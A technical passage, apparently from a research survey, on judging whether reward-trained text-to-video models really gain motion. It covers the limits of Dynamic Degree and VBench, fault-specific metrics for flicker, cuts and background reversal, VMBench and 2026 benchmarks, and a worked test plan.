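One result suggests that part of the motion *SHIFT* preserved was camera movement. VisionReward, a learned judge, answered eight yes/no questions about motion in the Wan2.2 videos, four of them about camera movement. *SHIFT* beat ordinary fine-tuning by 8.2 percentage points across all eight questions and by 10.2 across the four camera questions, so its lead on the other four was about 6 points.

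## How can one tell whether a gain in motion is real?

A gain in motion is real if the things the prompt describes move more and their movement looks right. No single score measures both, so a researcher needs one measure for the amount of movement, another for its quality, and tests for the faults that can inflate the measured amount.

### Why a higher Dynamic Degree proves little

Dynamic Degree counts drift and flicker as movement, and when a generator has been trained on a flow reward, the metric repeats much of the reward's calculation. Its link with human judgement is also loose. In *VMBench*, a motion benchmark by Ling, Zhu and colleagues (2025), three experts rated 1,200 clips from six generators. RAFT flow, calculated as in VBench, was a rough guide to the amount of movement, with a rank correlation of 0.48 with the experts' ratings of how much moved. It was no guide to the quality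 of movement, with correlations of −0.17 for smoothness, −0.17 for whether objects kept their shape, and −0.22 for whether they stayed in existence.

Other comparisons disagree on whether automatic motion scores correlate positively or negatively with human ratings. *MSVBench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.53 between Dynamic Degree and human ratings of motion quality, while *EvalCrafter* (2023) reports −0.43 between its flow score and human ratings of motion amplitude. The mix of generators tested may explain the difference. More flow goes with better clips if the most common fault is stillness, but with worse clips if large flow mostly comes from broken frames. Reward training changes which faults are common, so a correlation measured on other models' clips may not hold for the trained model.

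### What an average can hide

VBench's overall score combines Dynamic Degree with several measures that are highest for still video, and the figures that Huang and colleagues published show how much a model could gain from this. Suppose the overall score rescales each measure to the range between the paper's lowest and highest reference values and gives Dynamic Degree half weight. The author calculated what would happen if each of the paper's four generators froze every clip. Dynamic Degree would fall to zero, but the gains in subject consistency, background consistency, flicker and smoothness would outweigh the loss. The video-quality part of the score would rise by 0.5 to 2.3 points. (The part that measures agreement with the prompt would probably fall, since it includes human actions.)

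An average can also make two different models look alike. *MSBench* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for videos made of several shots, scores the amount of motion and its physical plausibility separately. Wan2.6 scored 70.8 for motion and 83.7 for plausibility, and Seedance 2.0 scored 61.7 and 92.2. Their averages are almost the same, 77.3 and 77.0, although Wan2.6 produced more motion and Seedance 2.0 produced more plausible motion.

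Appearance scores are weak evidence that motion is realistic. *HumanScore* (2026), which checks generated people against biomechanics, compared its results for 13 models with VBench's scores for image quality, aesthetic quality and subject consistency. Its anatomy scores correlated with the VBench scores at 0.67 to 0.81, but its kinetics scores correlated at only 0.19 to 0.35. A model can therefore improve on all three VBench scores with little change in how plausibly its people move.

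### Measures for particular faults

Flicker is easier to see once the movement has been taken out. Rakheja, Ashdhir and colleagues (2025), in *World Consistency Score*, propose moving each frame $I_t$ along the estimated flow to predict the next one, $\hat I_{t+1}$, and measuring what the prediction misses:

$$\text{FP} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\frac{\lVert I_{t+1}-\hat I_{t+1}\rVert_1}{\lVert I_{t+1}\rVert_1}$$

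A perfectly predicted clip scores 0, but averaging over the whole frame understates local flicker. If a patch covering 5% of the frame is wrong by 20 brightness levels and the frame's average brightness is 100, the score is only 0.01. Over the patch alone, it would be 0.2. A researcher should therefore also calculate the score over the fastest 5% of pixels, whose motion a flow reward rewards. The flow should come from a different network than the reward's, because a network that matches a leaf to the wrong one will also use the wrong leaf to predict the next frame, making the error look small.

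Rakheja and colleagues propose the measure without validation results and warn that cuts and shaking can raise it. Results for similar measures are mixed. In *EvalCrafter*, warping error correlated at 0.69 with human ratings of temporal consistency. In Ling and colleagues' data, it correlated at −0.19 with smoothness. They call this counterintuitive, but the negative sign would be expected if they used the raw error, which is higher for worse clips. The error also correlated at 0.33 with the amount of motion. Clips that move more tend to have a larger error, so the measure can fairly compare only clips with similar amounts of movement.

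VBench's flicker score avoids that problem by using only still scenes. It equals $(255-S)/255$, where $S$ is the average difference between neighbouring frames. To keep only still scenes, the program estimates optical flow and discards clips with apparent motion. If flicker is strong enough for the flow network to mistake it for movement, the filter removes the clip, and the score covers only the calmer ones. A model that has learned to add movement to every scene benefits in the same way. Researchers should therefore publish the number of discarded clips next to the score.

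Huang and colleagues used a human study to justify measuring flicker on still scenes. People ranked four generators for flicker on still, slightly moving and moving clips, and the three rankings correlated at about 0.99. This is good evidence that still scenes are enough to rank ordinary generators by flicker. The evidence is weaker for a generator trained on a flow reward, which may flicker only where the prompt calls for movement.

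The Hard-Cut score from Kim and colleagues relies on CLIP, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. With $s_t$ as the similarity of neighbouring frames at 8 frames per second, the score is

$$\text{HC} = \operatorname{median}_t s_t - \min_t s_t$$

multiplied by 100. If neighbouring frames usually have a similarity of 0.98 and one pair has 0.85, the score is 13. The formula uses only the worst pair, so a second cut adds nothing. Ordinary clips from their three generators already averaged between 3.5 and 8.1, so the useful comparison is with the same generator before training. Huang, Liang and colleagues deal with cuts differently, by detecting them first and measuring motion only within each shot.

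Background motion reversal, also from Kim and colleagues, measures how much the background turns back on itself. A program averages the flow of the background in each frame pair, giving more weight to faster pixels, to get one vector $b_t$. The median over the first half of the clip gives a reference direction $\hat b$. The score is the share of later movement along that direction that goes backwards:

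$$\text{BMR} = \frac{\sum_{c_t<0}\lvert c_t\rvert}{\sum_{t}\lvert c_t\rvert}$$

where $c_t$ is the component of $b_t$ along $\hat b$, and both sums run over the second half of the clip. A steady pan scores 0, and a pan to the right followed by an equal pan to the left scores 1. In Kim and colleagues' test of HunyuanVideo-1.5 with a required last frame, where Dynamic Degree hardly changed, reversal rose from 0.305 to 0.585. The score is a ratio, however, so if the background hardly moves, tiny errors in the flow decide it. It should be read together with the total amount of background flow.

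VBench's motion-smoothness score also tests for jerky movement, but its correlation with human ratings of smoothness was only 0.18 in *VMBench*, and its correlation with the amount of motion was −0.40. A model can thus improve its score by generating videos with less motion.

The table gives the author's expectations, based on the formulas, for five faulty clips.

| Clip | Flicker after compensation | Hard-Cut | Background reversal | Motion smoothness |
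|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still photograph with random jitter | near 0 | near normal | about 0.5 | falls |
| Flickering patch in a still scene | rises slightly | near normal | unreliable | falls slightly |
| One hard cut | rises | high | little change | falls slightly |
| Steady pan over a still photograph | near 0 | near normal | 0 | little change |
| Person gliding too fast | near 0 | near normal | little change | little change |

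The last two clips pass every test. A researcher has to estimate the camera's movement separately to detect drift, and needs a judge that can recognize normal human movement to detect excessive speed.

### VMBench and human perception

Ling and colleagues built five metrics to match how people judge movement. The table gives the rank correlation with the expert ratings for each of them, for RAFT flow, and for the best of the other metrics they tested, which include five vision-language models.

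| What experts rated | How the metric works | *VMBench* metric | RAFT flow | Best older metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | A video network sorts clips into five grades | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Smoothness | Counts frames where picture quality suddenly drops | 0.77 | −0.17 | 0.37 |
| Object integrity | Counts abrupt changes in limb lengths and joint angles | 0.66 | −0.17 | 0.35 |
| Amount of motion | Follows points on the main subject | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
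| Temporal coherence | Counts objects that vanish or appear without cause | 0.55 | −0.22 | 0.32 |

The paper reports an average of 0.62 for its own metrics, although these five figures average 0.67. Either way, its metrics agree with the experts' ratings much better than the older metrics do. The comparison favours them, since the experts rated the same five qualities that the metrics were designed to measure. In 70.6% of cases, the metrics together picked the clip that the experts preferred, so they are still unreliable for single clips.

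Expert ratings of the amount of motion and of object integrity correlated at −0.18, so objects tended to hold together slightly less well in clips with more motion. This is a reason to report the amount of motion separately. Wan2.1 had the best average in the benchmark but scored 17.9 for amount of motion, below HunyuanVideo's 26.1 and CogVideoX's 24.6. The published averages also exaggerate its lead. The paper gives Wan2.1 an average of 78.4, but its five scores average 65.7, against 64.3 for HunyuanVideo.

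Two details matter for anyone who wants to use these metrics to check a motion reward. The first concerns amount. The metric finds the main subject, follows points on it, and calculates

$$\text{PAS} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min\!\left(\frac{\bar D_t}{\tau_s},\,1\right)$$

where $\bar D_t$ is the points' average displacement in pixels and $\tau_s$ is a threshold for that type of scene. *VMBench* presents this as isolating the subject from the camera. The formula does ignore the background, but it doesn't subtract the camera's movement from the subject's. If a photograph of a person shakes, the person's points shake with it and earn a score. If the camera follows a runner, her points stay in place and she earns almost nothing. A researcher can correct this by following background points as well and subtracting their movement.

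The common-sense metric is not an independent check on a generator trained with VideoAlign, because Ling and colleagues trained the metric's network on 10,000 generated clips that VideoAlign had ranked in pairs. The metric may also have inherited VideoAlign's tolerance of still video.

Despite its name, the smoothness metric measures blur and artefacts in individual frames. A video of a sharp but shaking photograph of a person would get full marks for smoothness, object integrity and temporal coherence.

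### Benchmarks from 2026 that separate amount from quality

*MSBench* is the clearest example. Five annotators rated 218 clips on each of its motion measures. It measures the amount of motion using a metric from an earlier benchmark, DEVIL, whose developers calibrated it on human ratings. It measures plausibility using a vision-language model, Qwen3.8, that checks for deformed bodies, vanishing objects and impossible interactions.

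| *MSBench* measure | Agreement for single clips | Agreement for whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of motion | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Physical plausibility | 0.31 | 0.66 |

The plausibility judge is fairly good at ranking generators but poor at rating a particular clip. Averaging over hundreds of clips cancels much of its error, which helps in a final test. A training reward compares only a few clips for one prompt, so it lacks this advantage. The system-level figures are also uncertain, since with 14 systems a correlation of 0.66 is consistent with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.9.

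Huang, Liang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Doubao-Seed-2.1-lite, a judge from another model family. The overall ranking of the systems hardly changed (0.996), but plausibility scores for individual clips depended more on the judge.

Two other projects are more useful for their rating methods. *Analytic Score Optimization for Multi Dimension Video Quality Assessment* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collected separate scores for motion quality and motion amplitude on about 40,000 clips. At least three trained raters scored each clip from 1 to 5 and ticked specific faults, such as camera shake. Most of the clips are real footage, so a judge trained on them may have had few examples of melting limbs. *MotionInsight* (2026) covers generated video. Three annotators rated how well a chosen object kept its identity, moved continuously and obeyed physics, and they picked causes of failure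 from a list of 12. Their agreement was 0.74 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They did not rate the amount of motion, so an object that barely moves could score well.

### A worked test plan

Suppose a developer wants to add a RAFT-based flow reward to a text-to-video model that has lost most of its motion. Testing starts before any training.

The first step is to attack the reward. The developer takes 100 clips from the untrained model and makes doctored copies of each: frozen, jittered, panned, zoomed in and out, sped up, cut in the middle, and given a flickering patch. If one kind of copy regularly scores above the originals, the developer can change the reward or at least know which fault to look for later. Li and colleagues ran such attacks on learned judges and on a composite reward for video editing, and *PhyMotion* tested its reward on distorted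 and clean clips.

The developer then needs a control run with all the same rewards except the motion reward. Choi and colleagues had one for Wan2.1 but not for SkyReels. Ideally the developer would repeat both runs with different random seeds and save clips for the same prompts at several points during training.

The test prompts fall into three groups because each exploit produces a different pattern of results across them. The entries below are the author's expectations.

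| Prompts | Real gain in motion | Camera drift | Flicker or jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still scene, fixed camera | No change | Camera movement rises | Flow rises, with more flicker or reversal |
| Still scene, moving camera | Camera follows the instruction better | Camera moves more, whatever the instruction | Flow rises, path no closer to the instruction |
| Moving subject, fixed camera | Subject moves more against the background | Camera movement rises, subject's does not | Flow rises, subject travels no farther |

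Detecting a rise in Dynamic Degree from 54% to 64% with 80% probability takes about 380 clips per model, or roughly five for each of 72 prompts, so one clip per prompt is too few. Ackermann and colleagues separated static from dynamic prompts when they tested *GeoFlow*. Choi and colleagues published VBench's flicker and camera-motion scores for SkyReels along with Dynamic Degree, but none of these scores shows whether the camera moved in clips where it should have stayed fixed.

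The automatic measures should share no statistic with the reward. If the reward uses RAFT, Dynamic Degree should not be the main evidence, because it also uses RAFT. A point tracker can measure how far the subject moves relative to the background, and the fault tests above can use a second flow network. Wang and colleagues met this condition by training on a vision-language judge and testing with RAFT. *Stream4D* met it only in part, by using a second reconstruction model.

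The next check uses a vision-language judge that isn't told what the reward is or which model made each clip. The judge sees every pair of clips in both orders and rates separately how much the subject moves and whether the movement is believable. *Stream4D* ran a judge under these conditions, but at five frames per second, which is too slow to show jitter. The developer should show the judge short stretches at the full frame rate and repeat the test with a judge from another model family.

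People then answer the same two questions on a smaller sample and tick the faults they see. About 200 pairs give an 80% chance of distinguishing a 60% preference from an even split. Furuta and colleagues asked raters only to accept or reject whole clips, and Choi and colleagues reported no human ratings. *Stream4D* asked raters about motion and overall quality, using 50 pairs. *PhyMotion* came closest to the split proposed here. It compared naturalness separately and asked whether each person in the video moved too fast or too slowly.
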